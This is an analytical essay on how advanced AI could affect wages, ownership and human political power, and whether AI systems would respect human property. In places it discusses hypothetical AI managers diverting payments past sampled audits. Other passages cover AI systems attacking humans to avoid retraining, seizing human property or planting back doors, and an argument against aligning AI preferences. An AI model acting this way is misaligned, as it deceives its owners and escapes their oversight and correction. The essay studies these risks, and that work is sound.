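Barring AI systems from owning property protects people's total income but not their wages. In the one-good example, people who own everything grow richer as machines improve, while the wage falls in proportion. If a machine does the work of a hundred people instead of ten, the wage falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Everyone then depends on rent or on someone who receives it.

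The condition is also stricter than the example requires. If people keep a tenth of the land while machine productivity rises from 10 to 100, the number of people that land can support rises from 6.5 to about 1,300. The human population shrinks only if people lose land faster than its rent grows. With these values, rent rises about fivefold each time machine productivity doubles, so the human share of land would have to fall by more than four-fifths with each doubling.

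That comfort depends on getting ever more food from the same field by adding machine labour. If each person needed some minimum area however good the machines were, a falling share of land would eventually mean fewer people, as the proposition predicts. Korinek and Stiglitz agree that people who kept their own land and energy could keep using them whatever happened to prices. They worry that people would sell, because AI systems might be more patient and earn more from the land, and so could outbid other people.

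#### If AI systems do not need what people need

For a while, people and AI systems might compete little for resources. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI systems to bid at first for things such as silicon, which people hardly consume, while people benefit from cheaper goods. Competition for land and energy would become intense only later, once there were many more AI systems.

A great deal of energy is unused. Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that human energy use equals about 0.1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That looks too high, since the world uses about 20 terawatts and the Earth intercepts more than 170,000, which makes the fraction closer to 0.01 percent. But if energy use grew by 18 percent a year, as output does in Korinek and Suh's baseline case, it would rise ten-thousandfold in about 56 years. Long before then, solar panels would compete with crops for sunlight. More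 efficient machines would delay the conflict, and power from space could relieve it.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on which source of energy is cheapest for AI systems. If covering the whole Earth with solar panels is by far the cheapest option, he fears that people may be doomed. If fusion reactors in space cost almost as little, people may be fine. This condition could hold for a long time, but it depends on technology and prices that people might not control.

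#### If human labour stays essential

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) argues that people would not remain essential for long. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the work that growth depends on, which the paper calls bottleneck work, and may leave some of the remaining, supplementary work to people. Wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. They stay positive and on average exceed wages before AGI, but labour's share of income falls to zero.

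Wages hold up better in Restrepo's model than in Korinek's because long-run output depends only on computing power and labour, so a shortage of land can't push wages down. His result is therefore weak evidence that people could still afford a home, though it is good evidence that they could become unimportant to growth.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions the assumption that all work is equally hard to automate. Mathematics has been easier to automate than walking across a cluttered room or picking up an unfamiliar object. If automating essential physical tasks takes enough computing power relative to the supply, people could keep doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income. They would keep that share forever only if total computing power had a limit or no amount of it could automate those tasks. Repairing data centres might be such work, and AI systems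 would have good reason to pay for it.

A society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. But Korinek's condition concerns what AI systems need, and when people hire human priests, the money comes from other people. A law requiring every AI-run company to employ a human administrator would bring people income from AI systems for as long as those systems had to obey it. Reserving enough work to support all wages would also reduce output. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the limit on automation that maximises wages eventually gives up almost all of the output the economy could have produced.

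### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system might still pay people to work even if it did every job better. In their example, a tax lawyer earns $1,000 an hour from clients. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of legal work. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. The accountant is slower at tax returns but has a comparative advantage in them, because she gives up less valuable work to do them.

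Smith applies the idea to medicine and engineering. The figure for a human engineer is added here to complete his example.

| Worker | Value as a doctor | Value as an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, per unit of computing power | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Person, per hour | $200 | $50 |

The AI system is better at both jobs. Together they produce $2,200 if it works as an engineer and the person works as a doctor, but $1,050 if they swap jobs. A patient who wanted the AI doctor would have to pay at least the $2,000 its computing power could earn in engineering.

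Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system would gain by paying people to work if it is short of some resource that human workers do not use up and has something very valuable to do with more of that resource. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so it always has a use for more computing power. If computer chips are scarce, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers. Those workers don't use up chips, and it could pay them in energy or vaccine formulas.

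#### New workers on demand

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd objects that this comparative advantage would soon disappear in practice, because anyone could create new AI workers on new hardware and give each a job to specialise in. Strictly speaking, the human doctor would keep her advantage in medicine, but her wage might fall. An hour of her time is worth a fifth of what a unit of computing power produces in medicine, so patients will pay her at most a fifth of what that unit costs to rent. When a unit rents for $2,000, that limit is $400, well above the $200 her work is worth. If manufacturers make enough chips that a unit rents for $10, she can earn at most $2 an hour.

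Two dollars might go a long way, since the AI doctor would cost only $10 and other things made by AI labour would be similarly cheap. But rent for a flat would not fall with the price of chips. Her standard of living therefore depends on how much of her spending goes on land and other fixed factors, which comparative advantage does not determine.

Smith replies to this kind of objection that no amount of computing power would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because as AI produces more, society gets richer, demand for AI rises and its best uses become more valuable. But higher total demand does not make another unit of computing power expensive if manufacturers can supply it cheaply. Smith's argument holds only if there is a lasting limit on chip production that does not also restrict what people consume.

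As evidence for such a limit, he cites Rock's law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But Korinek and Stiglitz describe computing power per dollar as doubling roughly every two years, so it quadruples in the time the cost of a factory doubles.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes a different case for scarcity, arguing that chips are approaching the size of atoms. It compares a spacing of 48 nanometres in today's chips with the 0.34-nanometre width of a carbon atom and concludes that density can rise only about 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and shrinking a flat chip by that factor in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many components into the same area. Firms could also make more chips even if density stopped rising. Econlib's stronger point is that every chip needs land, capital and electricity, but people need those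 too.

#### Why trade does not guarantee a living wage

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if energy is what limits AI systems. People need energy to live, and by assumption an AI system can do the same work with less of it. Suppose a worker's food, heating and transport take 1,000 watts on average, and a robot that does her job takes 200. An AI system short of energy would pay her at most what 200 watts cost. Both sides would gain from that bargain if she had other income, but she could not live on the wage alone.

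A participant in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues further that if AI can replace people using fewer physical resources, it makes more economic sense to use the resources that sustain people to produce more AI labour. The market would direct resources this way if people had only their labour to offer, but someone who owned resources such as energy could choose to use them herself.

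Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but this did not save their jobs. Smith explains that their food was getting cheaper, but land for city stables and people's time to care for them had become more valuable in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer than before. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level. Horses were in a worse position than people are, however, because they could not own the land that had become more valuable.

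Smith concludes that the real economic danger is that AI could take the land and energy people need, so he favours limits on data centres. He also assumes throughout that people own the AI systems, and names AI ownership of its own means of production as a separate worry. If AI systems did own their means of production, people could still sell them land and other resources. Salib and Goldstein recognise that the gains from selling would end once people had sold these resources. After that, people would have to live on what they had bought with the proceeds and on the value of their labour.

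## How a smaller share could become a loss of control

People with a small share of a vast economy might live well and still have little say in what that economy does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who lost economic weight would also lose political and cultural influence, and that the loss could become permanent even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

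### How the loss would spread

Votes, boycotts and strikes help keep economies and governments serving people, but Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the fact that both need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and most consumers have money because they work. A café, for example, depends on customers who earn wages and on the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply its coffee.

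If AI systems did the work and kept the pay, they would also do much of the buying. If they did most of it, a builder choosing between flats and data centres would build more data centres, even if he had nothing against people.

Money also buys influence over laws and policy. Companies lobby, fund campaigns and buy media outlets. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. Governments decide who may own property and which contracts courts enforce. AI systems with a tenth of all wealth could pay for campaigns to loosen the limits on AI ownership, which would let them acquire more.

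Meanwhile, the state would need its citizens less. Governments have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the scholar Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence is much of the reason modern states respond to their citizens. A government that was funded by taxes on AI profits and used machines as police and soldiers would have little to fear from a tax strike or a mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue instead of taxes on its citizens.

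Redistribution would restore people's purchasing power, but it would make them more dependent on the state at a time when the state needed them less. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people living on a universal basic income might feel forced to become full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by winning larger payments for their group.

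Culture could change too. An ideology that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the place where the whole process starts, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If that is right, the process could begin before AI systems owned anything.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

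Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment as a situation in which people keep substantial wealth but gradually lose influence. The economy looks prosperous, but almost all of its activity might eventually serve AI operations. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain the law. Kulveit and colleagues compare people's cultural position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them.

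In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or producers might stop making things that only people need.

Producers are unlikely to abandon human customers who are still getting richer. If output grew a thousandfold and the human share fell to 1 percent, people would still spend ten times as much as before, so an insulin factory could cover its costs unless those costs rose a great deal. Absolute disempowerment would therefore come mainly from scarce inputs or a fall in human incomes.

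*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A country that let AI systems run its power grid but could still replace them would therefore depend on AI without being permanently disempowered.

### Which steps need AI systems to own assets

| Step | Needs AI-held assets? | If humans hold every title |
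|---|---|---|
| Workers lose bargaining power | No | Strikes fail because machines do the jobs |
| Production follows what AI systems want | Yes, unless AI managers divert owners' money | Production follows what human owners want |
| AI-held wealth buys political influence | Yes | Human owners and their companies buy it |
| States depend less on citizens | No | Governments tax the owners of AI instead of workers |
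| AI-made culture changes what people value | No | Companies sell it for profit |
| Owners lose track of what their firms do | No | AI managers decide and owners approve |

Even if humans own every asset, most citizens could lose their influence, though much of it would pass to other people. Davidson acknowledges this danger in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubts that the owners and rulers would also lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning the systems did not do what those people wanted. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

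For the owners to lose power too, holding title would have to stop giving them command over their assets.

### Owners who cannot supervise their managers

An owner who hires a manager faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The manager (the agent) knows more about the business than the owner (the principal) and may want something different.

The problem is worse when many people own small stakes. Suppose an AI manager spends $10 million a year of a company's money on its own projects, and an investigation that would expose this costs $50,000. The shareholders as a group would gain far more than they spent on it. But someone who owns a millionth of the company would recover only $10 a year, so she leaves the job to others, and the other small shareholders do the same. An investor with 5 percent would recover $500,000 a year and has good reason to investigate.

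Shareholders of American companies rarely overrule management today. By mid-May 2026, candidates for company boards had received about 96 percent support on average, and executive pay 92 percent, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026). Shareholders can also put forward proposals, but most are advisory, so a board may ignore them even if they pass. The *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) counted 622 shareholder proposals in the first half of the year at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. Those that reached a vote averaged 24 percent support, and 30 won a majority. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports 34 percent support for proposals about how companies are governed and 16 percent for environmental ones.

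These figures do not prove that shareholders lack control, because high approval could mean that directors already do what shareholders want. Votes on pay seem to have consequences. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* found that companies with adverse pay votes responded by consulting their investors, and that nearly all had support above 80 percent the next season, though some would probably have recovered anyway. Pay is also unusually easy to supervise, since companies publish it and investors can compare it across firms.

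An AI manager's daily decisions would be much harder to check. Suppose it makes a million payments a day and people can examine a hundred. If it diverts a single payment, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught that day, so only a penalty worth more than 10,000 times the payment would deter it. Random checks work better against large-scale diversion. If the manager diverted 1 percent of its payments, a day's sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the person checking would still have to recognise that a diverted payment, such as one for computing time, served the manager's goals and not the company's.

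Owners could pay for more checks, but they might then lose ground to competitors who don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an "erosion of control" in which firms replace human managers with AI to avoid falling behind, then need more AI to keep pace with the AI they already have. This could happen without anyone wanting it and without AI systems owning anything.

Owners might also lose the ability to judge the work. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how skill and reliance on AI change together. The model has two long-run outcomes with a threshold between them, so people who start out nearly alike can end up far apart. Delegation that improves results at first can also worsen them later. The paper concerns users of AI, not shareholders, but an owner who no longer understood her business would face a similar difficulty.

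### Would aligned AI systems act against their owners?

Davidson replies that an aligned AI manager would need little supervision. It would use its speed and knowledge for the owner, and a truthful AI adviser could warn her if anything went wrong. He thinks refusing to hand decisions to such systems could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their own advisers told them it was happening.

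Kulveit replied that this depends on whom the systems are aligned to. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. If a government's systems served the state as a whole, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship. Davidson wondered why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to a state would not pursue its formal aims, such as protecting its people.

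Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system do as it pleased afterwards, and rivals who refused such bargains could fall behind. This author also expected safe systems to perform so much worse than unsafe ones that competition would stop people from using them. Davidson counts such cases as misalignment, so part of the dispute is about what that word means. For example, an AI system that raises this year's profit as instructed obeys its owner but may not serve her interests.

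*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows formally how owners can harm their common interest even with obedient machines. Suppose ten firms share a market, and one of them replaces a worker who used to spend $100 on their products. The firm loses $10 of sales and its rivals lose $90. It may therefore automate even when the ten firms together would be better off if it didn't. In the basic model, a tax on automation equal to the rivals' loss corrects this. With N firms and lost spending of ℓ, the tax is

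ℓ(1 − 1/N),

which is $90 here. More productive AI widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly. Each firm automates to take customers from its rivals, but they all do the same and nobody gains any.

The formula also gives some support to Davidson, who expects a small number of leaders to coordinate, because the rivals' loss is $50 with two firms and zero with one. The loss would also be smaller if whoever received the saved wages spent them on the same products. The model covers only the link between jobs and demand, so it does not show that firms would go on to lose control of their machines.

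### Votes and the power of the state

Arbel and colleagues, who proposed the A-corp, expect people to keep political power even if AI-run companies come to control much of the economy. They point out that people would still vote and could bar AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it built a record of trustworthiness. They also think taxes might discourage work less among AI systems than among people, because AI systems may not value leisure. They add that without A-corps, the gains from automation might go to a few AI companies.

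Critics of this view accept that people would keep the vote but doubt that it would still decide much. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that elections would continue while representatives approved recommendations from AI systems that no human could properly evaluate, but it does not test this claim. Kulveit gives the British monarchy as an example of power that survives only formally. Officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say over them. A participant in the same discussion objected that kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and later monarchs gave way knowing this. On that reading, the history is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual one.

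Evidence from oil states is mixed. *Position* (2026), which advocates a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not depend on them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich by world standards. Their citizens have little say in government, so the two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites Norway, which invests its oil revenue for the public's long-run benefit. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on people who work and pay taxes. Norway shows that a state can share such income, but it does not show that a state would keep sharing it with people it no longer needed.

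#### When influence falls faster than wealth

The leakage model can show how much depends on whether money bends politics. As before, L is the leak from human-owned capital and M is the fraction of the gains on AI-held capital that returns to people, here through taxes. If h is the human share of wealth, then each time total wealth grows by a small percentage, h changes by that percentage multiplied by

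−Lh + M(1 − h).

Suppose M is 50 percent when people have full political influence. If votes count regardless of wealth, M stays at 50 percent. If influence depends on wealth, M might fall in proportion to h, or faster, in proportion to the square of h. These numbers are invented. The table gives the human share of wealth in the long run.

| Fraction of AI gains returned (M) | L = 10%, people start with 99% | L = 15%, people start with 99% | L = 10%, people start with 25% |
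|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, whatever people own | 83% | 77% | 83% |
| 50% × h | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% × h² | 72% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, people keep most of the wealth and would regain it even if their share fell to a quarter. In the last row, they would not recover from a quarter, because below about 28 percent they no longer have enough influence to stop the decline. If the leak exceeds 12.5 percent, their share falls to zero from any starting point.

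In this example, therefore, a feedback loop between wealth and politics makes the loss permanent only if human political influence shrinks faster than the human share of wealth. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as an open research question.

### Evidence from AI use

Researchers have so far studied parts of the process. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and a few users later said the messages had not sounded like them.

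Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more highly than average. This matters for culture because Davidson expects people to notice who flourishes and copy them. If people prefer interactions that weaken their judgment, companies have a reason to sell more of those interactions. But ratings given on the day do not measure how users felt a year later, and the researchers usually could not observe what users did after a conversation.

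Moderate or severe risk also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The people submitting feedback may have changed, so the rise might not reflect a change in Claude or its effects. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. All four describe the process in that paper as more permanent and structural than what they measured. For example, a person can rely on Claude for messages to her boyfriend while her country remains a healthy democracy.

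Testing the whole process would require clearer definitions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that no formal framework clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The second measure would reveal a loss of control that ownership records do not show.

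*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could bring to power governments that halt this progress, or cause unrest that damages the industry. Kulveit and colleagues address part of this objection by arguing that AI surveillance could let a state stop unrest before it became a threat. That requires the state to have such surveillance before most people turn against it.

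### Whether a peaceful decline would be bad

Barnett, who co-wrote *Life after work*, challenges the assumption that people should try to prevent their own disempowerment. He distinguishes a violent loss of power from a peaceful one, in which humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks but AI systems do not rob people or make the planet uninhabitable. He notes that many aristocrats prospered during industrialisation by investing in it, even as their class lost its dominance.

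Barnett's moral argument is that being made of silicon is no reason to deny someone a share in the future. Parents let a child grow up, make her own choices and perhaps become powerful, and he asks why an AI system with a comparable mind should not have the same freedom. He also imagines genetically engineered people whose makers rewrite their preferences whenever they stop wanting to serve. Most of us would find that horrifying, but he thinks much AI alignment research treats AI systems similarly. He accepts that caution is sensible while people know little about how such systems behave.

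Kulveit and colleagues hold that humanity's decline would be an enormous loss even if people remained comfortable, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. They imagine AI systems performing vast calculations for goals that mean nothing to people. Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have rich preferences and probably morally important experiences, in which case their projects could be valuable even if people did not share them. Nobody knows which expectation is right. Someone who cares mainly about people keeping control of their own future would see a loss either way.

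Moral arguments that give people no special standing could also be used against them. Duvenaud warned on 80,000 Hours that the resources one "legacy human" needs might support millions of simulated beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally superior, so keeping people alive would come to look irresponsible. Barnett could answer that taking those resources by force would not fit his definition of a peaceful decline. His defence therefore applies only if AI systems continue to respect human property once they hold most of the power.

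## Whether AI systems would respect human property

A legal claim to property is worth something only while courts, police and other owners honour it. People who lived on rent and dividends would depend entirely on their claims being honoured. AI systems that did most of the work, and perhaps ran much of the state, might be able to seize their property. Whether they would try depends largely on what they would lose by doing so.

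### Assadi's argument from self-interest

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems with their own property would have good reason to respect human property. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which published *Life after work*.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Goodwill explains part of their restraint, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that every other owner would wonder whose property would be taken next. People would stop working and investing, so even owners who lost nothing would find less to buy.

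Alaska is also a small prize. Divided among roughly 340 million other Americans, $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each.

Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth, AI systems own the rest, and seizing human property would destroy a fraction c of the total. AI systems hold 1 − h before the seizure and 1 − c after it, so they gain only if h is greater than c. If people own half of all wealth, AI systems gain unless the seizure destroys at least half of the total, but if people own 1 percent, a loss of 1 percent is enough to remove the gain. Dilution could therefore make human property safer, provided that taking it would still frighten other owners.

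In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi argues that the damage could be large by citing War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. He says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their population. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the effect of the policy alone. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, and taking it from people who produced nothing might do much less damage.

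Assadi thinks property can be secure without support from human instincts. Hunter-gatherer bands expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and they ridicule, shun or sometimes murder one who refuses. Large societies protect property because people who barely know each other need a settled answer to who may use what. AI systems would need such an answer too, whatever their goals. An AI system that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them. It would rebel only if it expected to get more paperclips that way, after allowing for the risk of failure.

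#### Where the argument stops working

A single AI system that outgrew everyone else could take human property without alarming other owners. Assadi gives a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Otherwise, he expects many kinds of AI system to enter the economy gradually and come to rely on its property law.

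Many AI systems could also act as one if they could make perfectly reliable promises to each other. They could then agree to take property only from people. Assadi doubts that their promises would ever be that reliable. Each system would have private information it preferred to hide, and neural networks are too opaque for one system to read another's intentions from its code. Several systems might jointly build a new one to enforce their treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

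AI systems might still coordinate far better than people do. Assadi replies that Amazon is much better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe. However, Amazon does not run the police, so the comparison is less reassuring for a world in which AI systems do.

People would give up part of their share for this protection, because AI systems have a stake in property only if they own some. Filan asked why anyone would build an AI system that could keep its wages. Assadi answered that developers would train systems to hand over much of their pay willingly, which would give companies a commercial reason to solve the alignment problem. Filan pointed out that a developer who could do this could make the system safe without giving it property. Assadi agreed that AI property would add nothing to human safety if alignment were certain to last forever. But he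 expects AI systems' values to drift over many generations, and wants property law to protect people once they have.

#### Hanson's case for shared law

In a 2009 passage that Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces, Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots with choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she cares mostly about whether the inhabitants obey the law and respect her property. He thought that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, people could enjoy a long and prosperous future, even in a robot-run world they found strange.

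On this view, people need robots to rely on a law that also covers people, because robots could not then weaken its protection without exposing themselves. Robots would not need to share people's values. But retirees in existing countries have further protection, because younger people expect to grow old and many have retired parents. AI systems might have neither reason to care about people who no longer work.

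### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein, who proposed private-law rights for AI systems, expect trade to prevent conflict between AI systems and humans. Without those rights, they argue, a developer owns its AI system and gains by shutting it down or retraining it if their goals differ, since the system would otherwise use valuable computing time for things the developer does not want. The state would support the developer. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to attack first.

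Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a two-player game between humans and AI systems, in which each side can attack or leave the other alone. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so retraining an AI system counts. Both sides have reason to make the effects of an attack permanent, because a surviving opponent could strike back. The model covers AI systems strong enough to have a chance of winning but not strong enough to attack without risk.

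The table gives the payoffs with and without AI rights. The final column comes from an earlier draft of Salib and Goldstein's article, in which peace includes repeated trade under enforceable contracts.

| Humans | AI systems | Payoffs without AI rights (humans, AI) | Payoffs with AI rights and repeated trade (humans, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Attack | Do not attack | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
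| Do not attack | Attack | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Do not attack | Do not attack | 3,000, 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Without AI rights, attacking is each side's dominant strategy, because it leaves that side better off whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking back brings 1,000 instead of 0. If the other side stays peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give each 3,000. The numbers are invented, and the result depends only on their order. It assumes that attackers have the advantage over defenders and that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over.

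A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Courts can enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each completed exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

#### How much trade peace requires

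Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, because attacking yields 1,000 and staying peaceful yields nothing. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and each thinks the other will attack with probability p. Staying peaceful then has an expected value of 6,000(1 − p), and attacking has an expected value of 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p). Peace is better only if p is below 50 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, p can be as high as 83 percent, but if it is worth only 5,001, even a 0.1 percent chance of attack is too high. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to attack, to show that people intend to trade.

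Their calculation also treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. They write that discounting future gains would only increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if the players are very patient. If each side values an exchange 0.1 percent less for every round it waits, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06 percent a round. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, daily exchanges of this size would meet that condition and monthly ones would not. Patience could speed up dilution, but it would also give AI systems a stronger reason to keep trading.

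#### If people have nothing to sell

The result depends on the assumption that people will continue to have something to offer. In the model, a side that attacks ends up with a total of 5,000 and loses whatever it gained from earlier exchanges. A real attacker would probably keep those gains, so only the prospect of future exchanges would deter it. Once AI systems expected fewer than 1,667 more exchanges, they would again gain more by attacking, however long the peace had lasted.

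Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights would not keep people safe if people had nothing to sell, because AI systems would then do best by attacking at once. They hope that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable. They add that AI systems might prefer buying people's resources to fighting over them, since fighting destroys some of what both sides want, but this reason for peace would no longer apply once people had sold everything.

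Selling labour protects people better than selling or renting out land. An attacker that kills a worker loses her labour, while one that kills a landlord can keep using the land without paying rent. However, human labour is also the thing most likely to lose its value.

Assadi's argument does not depend on AI systems wanting human labour, so it could still apply after wages had collapsed. People could live entirely off their property, which AI systems would leave alone for fear of losing their own.

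Evidence from human conflicts gives some support to both arguments. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which randomly chosen Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after being given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. The experiment is closer to Assadi's mechanism because it gave people a stake in assets rather than a trading partner. In both cases, however, each group had something the other could use.

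### Seizing property from one group

Filan's main objection is that AI systems could take human property without fearing for their own. Other Americans can easily imagine themselves in the Alaskans' position, but AI systems might see an obvious difference between owners who do useful work and people who do none, and expect a seizure to affect only the second group.

Assadi replies on AXRP that AI systems will become obsolete too. If progress continues, a system that is useful today will one day be unable to earn anything and will live on its savings, as people would. It would then regret having helped set a precedent that owners who do no work can lose everything. He also suggests, more tentatively, that some AI systems might want to retire.

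The most capable AI systems might have no such fear. Assadi thinks they would still need weaker systems, which might strike or demand higher pay after seeing what had happened to people. The weaker systems could even threaten to destroy their own data centres rather than give them up.

Filan answered that the strongest systems could take over the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Conquest would therefore tempt AI systems more than it would tempt Americans to conquer Alaska, since Americans could not fill Alaska with copies of themselves. Assadi responded that small models might always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case a system that destroyed them would have to build more.

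Filan also suspected that developers could keep upgrading AI systems, while human brains did not evolve to be upgraded. AI systems that expected upgrades would have less reason to fear obsolescence. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies. Neither could settle the point, since it depends on technology that does not exist.

Even an AI system that expected to become obsolete could do as well under a rule that protected only idle AI systems as under one that also protected idle people, as long as it trusted other AI systems to follow the rule. Assadi doubts that such distinctions last. He gives the example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews, but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

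Assadi also argues that AI systems are more likely to unite against people if people deny them rights. Slaves who revolted, for example, have sometimes massacred free people indiscriminately. If AI systems already owned property and worked in organisations alongside people, future conflicts might not divide humans from AI.

#### What happened after past seizures

Past seizures are a rough test of whether owners stop investing when a government takes property from a group they do not belong to.

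In the 1830s, the United States stripped the Cherokees and other tribes of their land, despite its treaties with them, and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake that hurt even the people who took the land, because other tribes became less willing to believe American offers, which made later wars worse. He gives no figures for investment, but settlers do not seem to have feared for their own titles. Cotton planters moved onto much of the land, and American cotton output grew several times over by 1860, despite a financial crisis in 1837. The loss of trust was mainly among other tribes, who had good reason to think they would be next.

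Assadi considers nineteenth-century Tasmania the most plausible case in which seizing everything was in the takers' interest. British colonists killed many native Tasmanians in a short war and sent the few survivors to a penal colony, where most died. The colonists took the island and turned much of it into sheep pasture, and their wool trade grew. Assadi attributes the seizure partly to a huge gap in technology and the lack of any Tasmanian authority the British could negotiate with. People could negotiate with AI systems, but the gap in ability between them might be even larger.

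Medieval England is a better example for Assadi. Salib and Goldstein mention Edward I's expulsion of the Jews in 1290, when the Crown took their houses and the debts owed to them. Four years later, Edward seized the English assets of the Riccardi, the Italian bankers who had long been his main lenders. There are no investment figures for the period, but belonging to a different group clearly had not protected the bankers. Edward's immediate reason for the seizure was a war with France, however, so he might have taken their assets even if he had never expelled the Jews.

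The two colonial cases support Filan's objection, because settlers took land from a clearly marked group and kept investing. The English case suggests that other owners have more to fear when a single ruler decides whose property to take. AI owners might therefore object more to a seizure by a powerful government than to one they carried out together. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and none involved a group whose work had lost its value.

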